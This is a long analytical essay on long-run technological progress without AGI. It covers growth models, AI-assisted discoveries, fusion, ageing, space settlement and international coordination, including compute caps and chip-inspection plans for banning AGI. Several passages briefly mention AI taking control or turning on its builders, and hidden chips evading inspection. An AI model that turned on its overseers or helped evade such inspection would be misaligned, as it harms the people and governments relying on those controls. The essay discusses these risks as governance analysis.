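Raising θ, s or h once makes technology grow faster for a while and end up at a higher level. The long-run growth rate changes only if one of the quantities keeps growing, or if λ or β changes. The table shows the effects of different changes if they happened when the decline began. It uses the same values as before. Research effort means θ(s × h × P)^λ.

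| Change | Technology in the long run (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| Research effort doubles | 2.4 |
| Research effort rises tenfold | 3.9 |
| Research effort rises a hundredfold | 8.4 |
| β is 1.6 instead of 3, as Ekerdt and Wu's correction implies | 2.4 |
| The population stays constant | No ceiling, but growth approaches zero |
| The population grows by 0.5% a year | No ceiling, and growth approaches 0.17% a year |

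Untapped talent is probably the largest existing reserve of research effort. Jones calls this "finding new Einsteins" and mentions people in China and India who never had the chance to become researchers, and women who faced barriers that kept them from becoming inventors. Giving them that chance would raise s, and would also raise h if they were more able than some of today's researchers. The gain could last for generations while countries built schools and laboratories. But the supply of people is finite, and even ten times as much research effort would only roughly double the final level of technology.

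More education raises ability, h, but with a similar limit. For ability to keep growing, each generation would have to learn more per year of school in proportion to what its parents knew, so a child whose parents had twice as much education would have to learn twice as fast. Jones sees essentially no evidence for this.

Better institutions would raise θ. Another of Hanson's readers argued that good support for inventors could bring more innovation than today even with a tenth of the population. If λ is 1, θ would have to rise more than tenfold for this to happen. Hanson is sceptical because companies and governments have long tried to encourage innovation without much success. Some reforms could still help a great deal, such as cutting the time scientists spend on grant applications, but the gain is limited by how much time is now wasted.

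A temporary boost to growth can still be worth having. Jones considers a reform that raises technology growth from its normal 1 percent a year to 2 percent. He calculates that half the boost is gone after 14 years if β = 3, but only after about 200 years if β = 0.2, the value for computer chips. If future research is more like chipmaking than farming, a one-off improvement could matter for as long as anyone can usefully plan.

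If fertility recovered enough for the population to grow again, the ceiling would disappear, though growth might be very slow. The UN gives only a 0.1 percent chance that fertility will return to 2.1 within thirty years in the 24 countries where it is below 1.4 and the population has already peaked. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound at most unless society changes greatly. In a version of Jones's model where people choose how many children to have, even the best possible policy cannot restore growth after a long enough decline.

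These forecasts cover decades, whereas the Empty Planet result assumes that the population will shrink for centuries. This is the most doubtful part of the argument, because nobody can confidently predict birth rates in the year 2300. Some religious groups have many children. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven per woman in recent decades. If such groups made up 1 percent of the population and grew by 2 percent a year while everyone else declined by 1 percent, they would be the majority after about 150 years, and the total population would be growing again before then. But their children might leave the group or have smaller families, as many people's children have done before.

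Tool AI raises θ, and what it can do depends on whether it keeps improving. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped getting better, technology would end up at 3.9 times its starting level instead of 1.9. If it raised θ by a constant percentage q every year for ever, long-run growth would be

g = (λn + q)/β

If the population shrank by 0.5 percent a year, researchers' productivity would have to grow by 3.5 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent. At that rate, researchers would have to become more than thirty times as productive every century.

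Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, describes how this might happen in GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*. In one of his models, machines keep taking over tasks but never take over all of them, and growth stays steady for centuries while people's share of the tasks becomes tiny. If research followed this pattern, AI would eventually do practically all of it, which we would have to call AGI, at least for research. In a world that never builds AGI, people presumably keep a substantial part of the research work, and that part becomes a weak link.

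The weak-link formula from the twenty-year models gives a rough estimate of the limit. Suppose AI did tasks that now account for 80 percent of research costs, instantly and at no cost, and that the elasticity of substitution between these tasks and the rest was 0.5. Research effort would rise fivefold, or up to 25-fold if every researcher moved to the remaining tasks and was equally good at them. Technology would then end up between 3.1 and 5.3 times its starting level. Nobody knows what share of research AI short of AGI could do, but if it were 95 percent, the same calculation gives between 5 and 13 times.

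## What people could still invent

Growth models treat technology as a single quantity, so they don't predict which inventions people would make. Slow technological progress could bring fusion power but not cities on Mars. AGI would mainly add ideas and labour to research. Some inventions are held back by a shortage of these, and others by a lack of money or permission, or by the time an experiment takes.

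### Inventors have more and more to learn

Before people can add to a field, they have to learn what others have already found. The Northwestern economist Ben Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Inventors can respond by studying longer, or by learning a narrower subject and working with people who know the rest. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor, for example, worked out the architecture of the microprocessor but did not know how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

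*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) finds both responses in American patents. The average patent listed 1.73 inventors in 1975 and 2.33 in 1999, and teams grew in all 36 fields examined. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6 percent increase in specialisation per decade.

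Inventors work in larger teams in fields where there is more to learn. Drug patents listed 2.91 inventors on average, while patents for amusement devices listed only 1.41. Yet in almost every field, people got their first patent at about 29. Jones argues that few people would enter a field that took far longer to learn but paid no better, so inventors in harder fields specialize more narrowly instead of starting later.

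The figures on age are the weakest. Jones took birth dates from a public website that gave a unique match for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and the matched inventors were not a random sample. Even if the trend is real and lasts a century, inventors would start only 6.6 years later than they do now. Someone who retires at 65 would lose 18 percent of a career that now begins at 29, which would reduce invention but not end it. The loss would be greater if people have their best ideas young, a possibility that Jones (2005) raises in *Age and Great Invention*.

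Existing AI lightens this burden. A language model is trained on text from many fields, so a chemist can get help with statistics without finding a statistician. But AI also adds to the burden when it produces results faster than people can learn them.

### What AI short of AGI has already discovered

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is not considered an AGI, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In 2022 DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists had worked out fewer than 200,000 shapes by experiment in about fifty years, sometimes taking years over a single one. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

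Mathematics has changed even faster. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search and that Anthropic's model Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that volunteers confirmed within a day that the proof establishes the right statement and that several independently written checkers accept it. One checker needed less than half an hour, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

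People will need much longer. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading 50 of those pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish them.

Some problems stay open for a long time even though their solutions are short. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. An internal Claude model found a counterexample.

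Computer scientists had also spent decades looking for the fastest way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that uses no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they credit GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas and themselves with checking and simplifying them. Another AI-assisted paper on networks, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), cited the result the same month.

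A major mathematical discovery can still have almost no effect on what people can make. Engineers will hardly notice the new method, for example, because the best earlier one was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build.

These results weaken the idea that problems people have failed to solve for generations must wait for AGI. They also show the burden of knowledge moving from finding results to understanding them. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone understood any of the proofs at the time. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, told him that the paper solving it was impossible to read without AI's help.

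### Why laboratories are harder

MIT Technology Review attributes AI's rapid gains in mathematics and programming to computers' ability to check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Laboratory results take much longer to check. A chemist has to make a catalyst before testing it, and an engineer may have to run a turbine blade for months to test it.

A correct proof also covers only the situation that the mathematics describes. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist, imagines an AI system that proposes a new kind of fusion plant producing a terawatt of electricity, more than a quarter of what the world now uses. The system might prove that the plant is safe, but "a theorem can only exist within a model" (Sahai, 2026, *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*), and somebody has to find out whether the model fits the real plant. Sahai wants research groups to spend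 a term or a year at a time understanding what AI has found. Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences similarly expects people to remain essential for choosing questions and judging results, according to Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*.

AI has also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing air and water. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released a solution in September and that Alpöge and a colleague announced a stronger one in November. Engineers had been designing aircraft with approximate solutions to those equations for decades, and they will keep testing the aircraft in wind tunnels.

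AlphaFold succeeded outside mathematics because biologists had already done the slow work of measuring protein structures. It learned from their public archive, and the organisers of a regular contest checked its predictions against new measurements. Few other fields have so much clean data on one well-defined question. Even so, knowing a protein's shape helps with only one step of drug development. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials still fail, mostly because they don't work or are harmful.

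Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people make too much of the difference between tasks with checkable answers and other tasks. He says AI is also improving quickly at work that is hard to check, and is only a couple of years behind there. He may well be right about judgment, though he allows that taste in choosing research questions could be improving more slowly. If he is right, AGI becomes more likely. But better judgment would not speed up slow experiments, such as those that must wait for tumours to grow in a control group.

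More money could shorten some of the waiting. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu suggests launching tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and replacing some drug tests with simulations. Clancy calls this speculative. They were discussing a world with AGI, but a rich society with good tool AI could also pay for parallel tests, though people would have to design more of them.

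### Fusion power

People could probably develop fusion power without AGI. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was far from a working power station, but it removed most of the doubt about the physics. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, should release ten times as much heat as its operators put into the fuel. They plan to start using the full fuel mixture in 2039.

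The remaining problems with fusion power are mostly engineering problems. Fusion releases neutrons that gradually weaken the reactor's walls, and nobody has tested a wall under those conditions for years on end. A plant also needs tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Producing one gigawatt of fusion heat for a year uses about 55 kilograms of it, more than the world's civilian stock, so a plant would have to make its own from lithium. Nobody has done this on the necessary scale.

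Better AI could suggest alloys for fusion machines and help control the fuel, which is so hot that it becomes an electrically charged gas called plasma. In 2022, DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a neural network to shape the plasma in a working machine. But to learn how an alloy holds up after five years of neutron bombardment, engineers must either wait five years or pay for a much stronger neutron source. Regulation is a smaller obstacle, at least in the United States, where the nuclear regulator decided in 2023 to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than fission reactors. Without AGI, fusion power would probably arrive later, and like Concorde, it could work but cost more than the alternatives.

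### Slowing human ageing

Several drugs make laboratory mice live longer. The best studied, rapamycin, often extends their lives by 10 percent or more. Mice live for two or three years, so researchers can see the result quickly, but a trial of the same drug in middle-aged people might take decades.

An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If a drug slowed ageing by a fifth from the age of 60, after five years its users would be biologically one year younger than people who had not taken it, and their risk of dying would be only 8 percent lower. After twenty years they would be four years younger and their risk 29 percent lower. To detect the 8 percent difference reliably, a trial would have to record about 16 times as many deaths as it would for the 29 percent difference. Researchers can therefore shorten a trial by recruiting more volunteers, but the number they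 need rises steeply.

AI might find a blood test that shows within months whether a drug is slowing ageing. Someone would still have to show, at least once, that people whose test results improve also live longer. The most promising use of more intelligence is probably finding much stronger treatments, because a trial can detect a large effect sooner and with fewer people.

Money and regulation add to the delay. American regulators approve drugs for diseases, and they do not count ageing as one. Researchers have spent about a decade trying to fund a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in about 3,000 older people, but no company can expect much profit from a drug whose patent has expired. Governments could fix both problems without AGI. Modest gains therefore look achievable this century with existing methods, but nobody knows which discoveries it would take to keep people young indefinitely.

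### Settling space

Reusable rockets have cut the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit from tens of thousands of dollars on the Space Shuttle to about three thousand. Engineers achieved this without AGI, and they could also build small bases on the Moon or Mars without it. A settlement would be harder because it has to make its own air, food, medicines and machine parts, while a base can import what it lacks.

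Long experiments are one bottleneck in settling Mars. From 1991 to 1993, eight people tried to live on what they grew in Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona. Oxygen fell from 21 percent to about 14 percent of the air within 16 months, and the managers had to pump more in. Nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy in Martian gravity, and finding out would take at least twenty years. Good opportunities to fly to Mars come only every 26 months, which leaves about 46 chances per century to send an improved design.

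The other bottleneck is labour. Every worker on Mars needs expensive housing and protection from radiation, so robots would have to do most of the building. People on Earth could steer robots on the Moon, where a signal arrives in just over a second. A signal to Mars takes 3 to 22 minutes, so robots there would have to handle unexpected problems on their own. General-purpose machines would help more here than in fusion or medicine. Without them, a large settlement is still conceivable, but it would need many more people and a government willing to pay for them for generations.

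Other stars are much harder to reach. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, would take about 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest one. A ship moving at 1 percent of the speed of light would take more than 400 years, and its crew or machines would have to repair whatever broke on the way. Of the goals in this list, this one is the most likely to be beyond people with tool AI.

### Molecular manufacturing and brain emulation

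In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build products by putting molecules in exact positions. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' fingers, made of atoms themselves, would be too thick for the job and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins by positioning molecules. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict what such machines could achieve, and recommended experiments.

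The main obstacle to building the molecular factories Eric Drexler proposed is a lack of ideas, because there is no accepted path to them from today's chemistry. Researchers now design new proteins with AI, which could be a first step. AGI might greatly speed up the search for a path, but it might also show that parts of Drexler's plan are physically impossible.

Brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it as software. In 1986 scientists published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons, but they still cannot reproduce all its behaviour from that map, partly because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. By 2024 they had mapped a fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. AI already traces neurons through microscope images, which would take people far too long, but people correct its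 mistakes. Measuring how living connections behave also requires experiments.

A working emulation of a skilled person could do that person's cognitive work and would be as easy to copy as any program. It would be AGI by the strict definition. A world that never builds AGI, for whatever reason, therefore never emulates a human brain either, although it could still emulate the brains of insects or mice.

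### Cleverer people

Embryo selection might raise inventive power without any new kind of machine. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already have embryos' genes read, and some companies offer to predict intelligence from them. The expected gain in IQ points from choosing the embryo with the highest prediction is roughly

gain = k × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the differences in IQ that the prediction accounts for. We divide by 2 because siblings are genetically more alike than strangers. The factor k depends on the number of embryos and is 1.54 for ten. The gain is 3.6 points if R² is 5 percent and 5.2 points if it is 10 percent. It would be 11.5 points if R² were 50 percent, which is far better than any current predictor achieves.

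If embryo selection raised IQ by an average of 5 points, the share of selected children who score above 145 would nearly triple. But if only 3 percent of children came from selected embryos, the total number of people above that score would rise by 5 or 6 percent. A child selected in 2027 would reach the usual age for a first patent in the late 2050s. If many parents wanted it, selection could help offset the expected decline in the number of inventors, but this would take several generations.

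Brain–computer interfaces have let paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. For a healthy researcher, this would be no improvement on talking. To reduce the growing amount of study researchers need before they can make discoveries, an implant would have to write understanding into the brain, and nobody knows how to do that.

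### Many narrow machines

Drexler has also suggested a substitute for AGI itself. In 2019 he argued that developers could build a large collection of specialised services, including some that design and test new services, and that together these services could do whatever an AGI could do. One service might propose molecules, another might plan their synthesis and a third might check them for toxicity, and none would have goals beyond its own task.

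If the services covered practically all cognitive work and coordinated themselves, together they would meet the strict definition of AGI, even though no single service did. In a world without AGI, people therefore still have to coordinate the services or do the work they don't cover.

Arvind Narayanan expects such gaps to last. He thinks people can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but will keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. He also warns that researchers who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas, so each could produce more without science as a whole moving faster. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) likewise expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. These predictions come from people with a settled view, but they fit what has happened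 in software, where the amount of code has multiplied without a similar rise in finished products.

The services could still help researchers a great deal. A fusion team could use them to search for alloys and run simulations, while physicists decide what to build. The services would help least with goals that nobody can yet break down into tasks, such as stopping ageing.

### Beyond human reach, or only later?

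Some people who think about the very long run believe that goals such as interstellar settlement are practically out of reach without advanced AI, because they involve too many hard problems at once. Others, following Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, expect people to achieve these goals eventually as long as research continues. People can hold either view while agreeing about every technology above.

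A model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones makes the disagreement clearer. Clancy explains a simplified version in *What if we could automate invention?* He measures technology by how much energy a civilisation can use, and calls each tenfold increase a step. The first step takes a century if the number of inventors grows by 0.7 percent a year, which doubles it over that time. Each further step takes twice as much work as the one before.

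If robots did all the inventing, a richer economy could build more of them. If each step multiplied the number of robots by ten but only doubled the work needed for the next, each step would take a fifth as long as the last, so a step that took a century would be followed by one of 20 years and then one of 4. If machines can do only some of the tasks, and every task is essential, the tasks left to people limit the pace. Suppose machines take over 2.3 percent of the remaining tasks each year and the people they replace move to the others. The labour available for each human task then grows by 3 percent a year, and civilisation eventually advances one step every 23 years, with no further acceleration even when machines do 99 percent of the tasks.

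The table applies these assumptions to a few other cases. Three steps would mean using a thousand times as much energy as today.

| Automation of research | Population | Time for three steps | Time for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grows 0.7% a year | 300 years | 1,000 years |
| None | Constant | About 1,000 years | About 148,000 years |
| None | Shrinks 0.5% a year | Never | Never |
| Machines take over 90% of tasks at once, then no more | Shrinks 0.5% a year | About 140 years | Never |
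| 2.3% of remaining tasks every year | Shrinks 0.5% a year | About 165 years | About 440 years |
| 2.3% of remaining tasks every year | Grows 0.7% a year | About 115 years | About 280 years |

"People would only take longer" is true in the second row, but a great deal could go wrong in 148,000 years. "Never" appears only in the rows where the population shrinks and machines stop taking over new tasks. In those rows, people run out of inventors before they finish, even though no single invention is too hard for the human mind. The model does not include ideas that people could never have, and the mathematics of 2026 is poor evidence that such ideas exist, since a person working with a tool found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

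The result also depends on every task being essential. If scientists could make as many discoveries with fewer experiments and more data analysis, machines that were good only at analysis could replace much of the human work, and progress could accelerate without AGI. Besiroglu leans toward this view. He estimates that with three quarters of all tasks automated, ten times as many digital workers could raise output as much as doubling every human input. Clancy replies that past automation has not sped up growth, much as Charles Jones argues about computers. He suspects that a large share of research tasks are essential. The trials needed for ageing and the neutron tests needed for fusion suggest that he is right about those two fields. Besiroglu's view may fit drug chemistry better, because simulation can replace more of the laboratory work there.

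The scenarios in the last two rows eventually no longer fit a world without AGI, and neither does Ben Jones's model in which machines take over almost all research. After ten steps with a growing population, people would be doing less than 0.2 percent of their original research tasks. After three steps they would still be doing about 7 percent, so at least that much progress is compatible with a world where machines never take over completely.

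## What people could still coordinate

Some of what people want from the future depends more on agreement than on inventions. Everyone who fishes in the same sea would gain if they all caught less, but each boat does better by catching more. Deliberately not building AGI is a similar problem, since a government may want everyone to stop but fear being the only one that does.

### What treaties have achieved

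Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease, 10 to 15 million people a year still caught it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Although this was during the Cold War, the Soviet Union had proposed the campaign and donated much of the vaccine, and an American ran it. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because the virus lives only in humans and causes a visible rash, and one cheap dose of vaccine protects for years. Health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Polio, which most infected people carry without symptoms, has not been eradicated despite a campaign that began in 1988.

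In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls. Few companies made CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Scientists can also detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again.

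Climate agreements have done less. Governments have negotiated since the early 1990s, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. Almost every business and household uses these fuels, and for a long time the substitutes cost more. Nuclear arms control is another partial success. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

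The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme. The programme included work on smallpox, which the Soviet Union was also helping to eradicate.

| Problem | Who had to cooperate | Cheap substitute? | Easy to detect cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Countries with outbreaks and a few donors | Not needed | Yes | Eradicated |
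| CFCs | A few producers at first | Yes | Yes | About 99% phased out |
| Climate change | Almost everyone | Only recently | Mostly | Emissions still above 1990 levels |
| Nuclear weapons | Mainly two countries | No | Missiles yes, warheads less so | Over 80% fewer warheads, but the main treaty has expired |
| Biological weapons | Any country with good laboratories | Other weapons | No | Large secret Soviet programme |

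These features are easier to recognise afterwards. Chemical companies said CFCs would be hard to replace until the threat of regulation gave them a reason to look for substitutes. Still, the pattern suggests which projects people could manage without AGI. Guinea worm disease fell from about 3.5 million cases in 1986 to 15 in 2024, without a vaccine or a drug. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, to stop people buying the genes of a dangerous virus, would involve a limited number of companies.

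Tool AI could help make substitutes cheaper, for instance through better batteries, and help find methane leaks in satellite images, but it can't reduce the number of governments that have to agree.

### The Habermas Machine

AI might also help people reach agreement in the first place. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested this on 5,734 people in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

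Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to one another. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, and a language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election. Members then ranked the leading drafts themselves, criticised the winner in writing and received revised versions.

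In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues also trained human mediators for 75 groups and promised them a bonus for popular statements. Group members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. In other groups, the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue widened by about 8 percentage points after AI mediation, equivalent to one person in 25 joining the majority. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge. Dissenters made up 29 percent of the average divided group, but their views received a weight of 36 percent in the AI's revised statements.

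Tessler and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit did not change.

The human mediators were amateurs and could not revise their statements after criticism. When a human's statement won, opinions converged about as much, so the benefit may come more from the procedure than from AI. The machine also doesn't check facts. Most importantly, nobody in these groups had to give anything up by agreeing, whereas governments at a climate summit argue about who will pay.

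*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should reason freely. Some people may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join discussions facilitated by AI, though they judged the idea without seeing what an AI mediator produces.

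Faster consultation could still be valuable. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the example of American kidney transplants, where patients and doctors helped design a widely praised new system for allocating organs, but the process took 20 years. The Habermas Machine writes statements in seconds, and newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once. But people still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf.

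### Agents that bargain for people

Experiments with AI negotiators have had promising results, mostly in small trades. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. Depending on the game, AI could suggest offers, comment on the players' own offers, or bargain for them. Groups earned significantly more only when they could let AI do the bargaining. Even players who didn't use it gained, because the AI proposed better trades.

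Yet only 19 percent liked this arrangement best, while 44 percent preferred the adviser. Players with an adviser often changed or ignored its suggestions and made the less profitable trades that people usually make.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees without asking for approval, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel trials, where nobody exchanged the goods, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People with weaker agents rated their deals just as fair. If governments relied on such agents, a poor country with a weaker agent could accept worse terms without noticing.

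AI doesn't always bargain better than people. In *PieArena* (2026), a language model captured about 60 percent of the gains in one case but had no significant advantage over people in another. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that agents would let firms bargain with suppliers that are not worth a human negotiator's time, but that any systematic error would affect all those contracts.

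In these trades, both sides could expect to receive what they had agreed on. Rival governments often know roughly what a good arms treaty would contain, but hesitate because they expect the other side to cheat. So AI negotiators would probably help more with fishing quotas or shared rivers than with a treaty between enemies.

### Why rivals find it hard to stop

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments prevent AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and encourage tool AI instead. Aguirre helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies.

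"What happens if we build AGI on our current path?", a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, lists four ways the race for AGI could end. The racers could agree to stop, or someone could force them to. One of them could win and stop the others. They could destroy one another's ability to continue, or several could build superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre expects a race that nobody stops to end in war or in AI taking control. But no country will stop alone if it thinks its rivals will carry on.

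How much governments would want to cheat depends on what they expect from AGI. Suppose that being first would be worth W to a country, that a disaster would cost it L, and that the probability of disaster is p. If nobody punishes cheating, a country gains on average from secretly building AGI only if

(1 − p)W > pL

p < W/(W + L)

If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning the race to AGI would be good, cheating on an agreement to stop does more expected harm than good once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 percent. A government that believes the chance is that high mainly needs to know that the others have stopped too. A government that thinks AGI is safe would cheat whenever it could get away with it, so the agreement would also need penalties.

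Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sees a similar difference between AI and nuclear weapons. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that a country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to harm it, and that a president could hardly use them to become dictator. He thinks AI could turn on its builders or help someone seize power at home. If governments came to agree with him, they would have more reason to limit AI than they had to limit nuclear weapons.

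### What inspectors would check

Inspectors can see the equipment used to train AI models, though not the ideas behind them. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.

The AI Futures Project has published a detailed inspection plan called Plan A. Scott Alexander, who supports the plan and wrote parts of it, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would let chip factories sell only to licensed customers, and would use sales records to trace existing chips. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of these. The chips would go to registered data centres, where each country's inspectors could check what the other was doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment could be ready in one or two years. The AI Futures Project expects the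 first equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add at most about 1 percent to the price of a new data centre.

Limits on individual models are harder to set. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre suggests capping the computation that goes into a model at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the speed at which it runs at 10²⁰ operations a second. The chips themselves could enforce these caps by reporting their location, connecting only to approved chips, and stopping work unless a regulator renewed their licence.

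The cap of 10²⁷ is about 50 times the computation that outside experts think OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year, they would have reached the cap about three years after GPT-4. Governments that adopted it today might therefore have to raise it or forbid models that companies already sell. Aguirre admits that computation is a crude measure of danger. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous at once.

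To keep an agreement going, governments need both inspections and a way to make joint decisions. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half of a deal, because it explains how governments would monitor each other's computing but not how they would make those decisions. New START had a joint commission for disputes, and an AI treaty would probably have a greater need for one, because governments would find it harder to agree on what counts as dangerous research than on what counts as a missile.

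### Cheaper training makes a ban harder

Going by Genewein and colleagues' figures, better chips and algorithms make a model with given abilities several times cheaper to train each year. A ban would presumably slow this fall in cost. The table shows what a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost later if costs fell more slowly.

| Yearly fall in cost | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
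|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $28 million | $134,000 | $18 | Under one cent |
| 5% | $599 million | $277 million | $77 million | $6 million |

According to Alexander, better chips alone make computing about 30 percent cheaper each year. That trend can't continue for a century, but before then a university could afford the necessary computers, and inspectors could no longer find every project. Even if computing got only 5 percent cheaper each year, a rich individual could afford the training run after a century.

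A ban could therefore be permanent only if the cost stopped falling while the necessary equipment was still too large to hide. Physics might not set such a limit. Takahashi estimates that a computer as efficient as physics allows might match the brain on no more power than a household appliance.

Alexander accepts that this limits any ban to a few decades. He says stopping technical progress entirely might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. Aguirre also expects his caps to become harder to maintain, but argues that they would still provide valuable time.

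Chips that inspectors missed would become a problem sooner if algorithms kept improving. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a hidden 1.5 percent of the world's chips could do as much after four years as all the world's chips can today. The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would need more than ten years to become decisive. That estimate is plausible only if the agreement also slows research on algorithms or keeps the best ones from secret projects.

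People who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about how to slow that research. One expected researchers to find an algorithm that needs only modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict publication, as they have for radar and nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter warned that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. By one estimate in the discussion, about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing. If so, limits on data centres would slow most of it without censorship.

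### Forgoing AGI or delaying superintelligence

Aguirre would allow AI to be highly capable, general or autonomous, but not all three at once. Scientists could still use excellent tools, and Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* predicts that "we may lose surprisingly little". Aguirre admits that cures for many diseases would take longer.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026. The report sets out Plan A, which is a recommendation and not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in the late 2020s, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at AI that matches top human experts and use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

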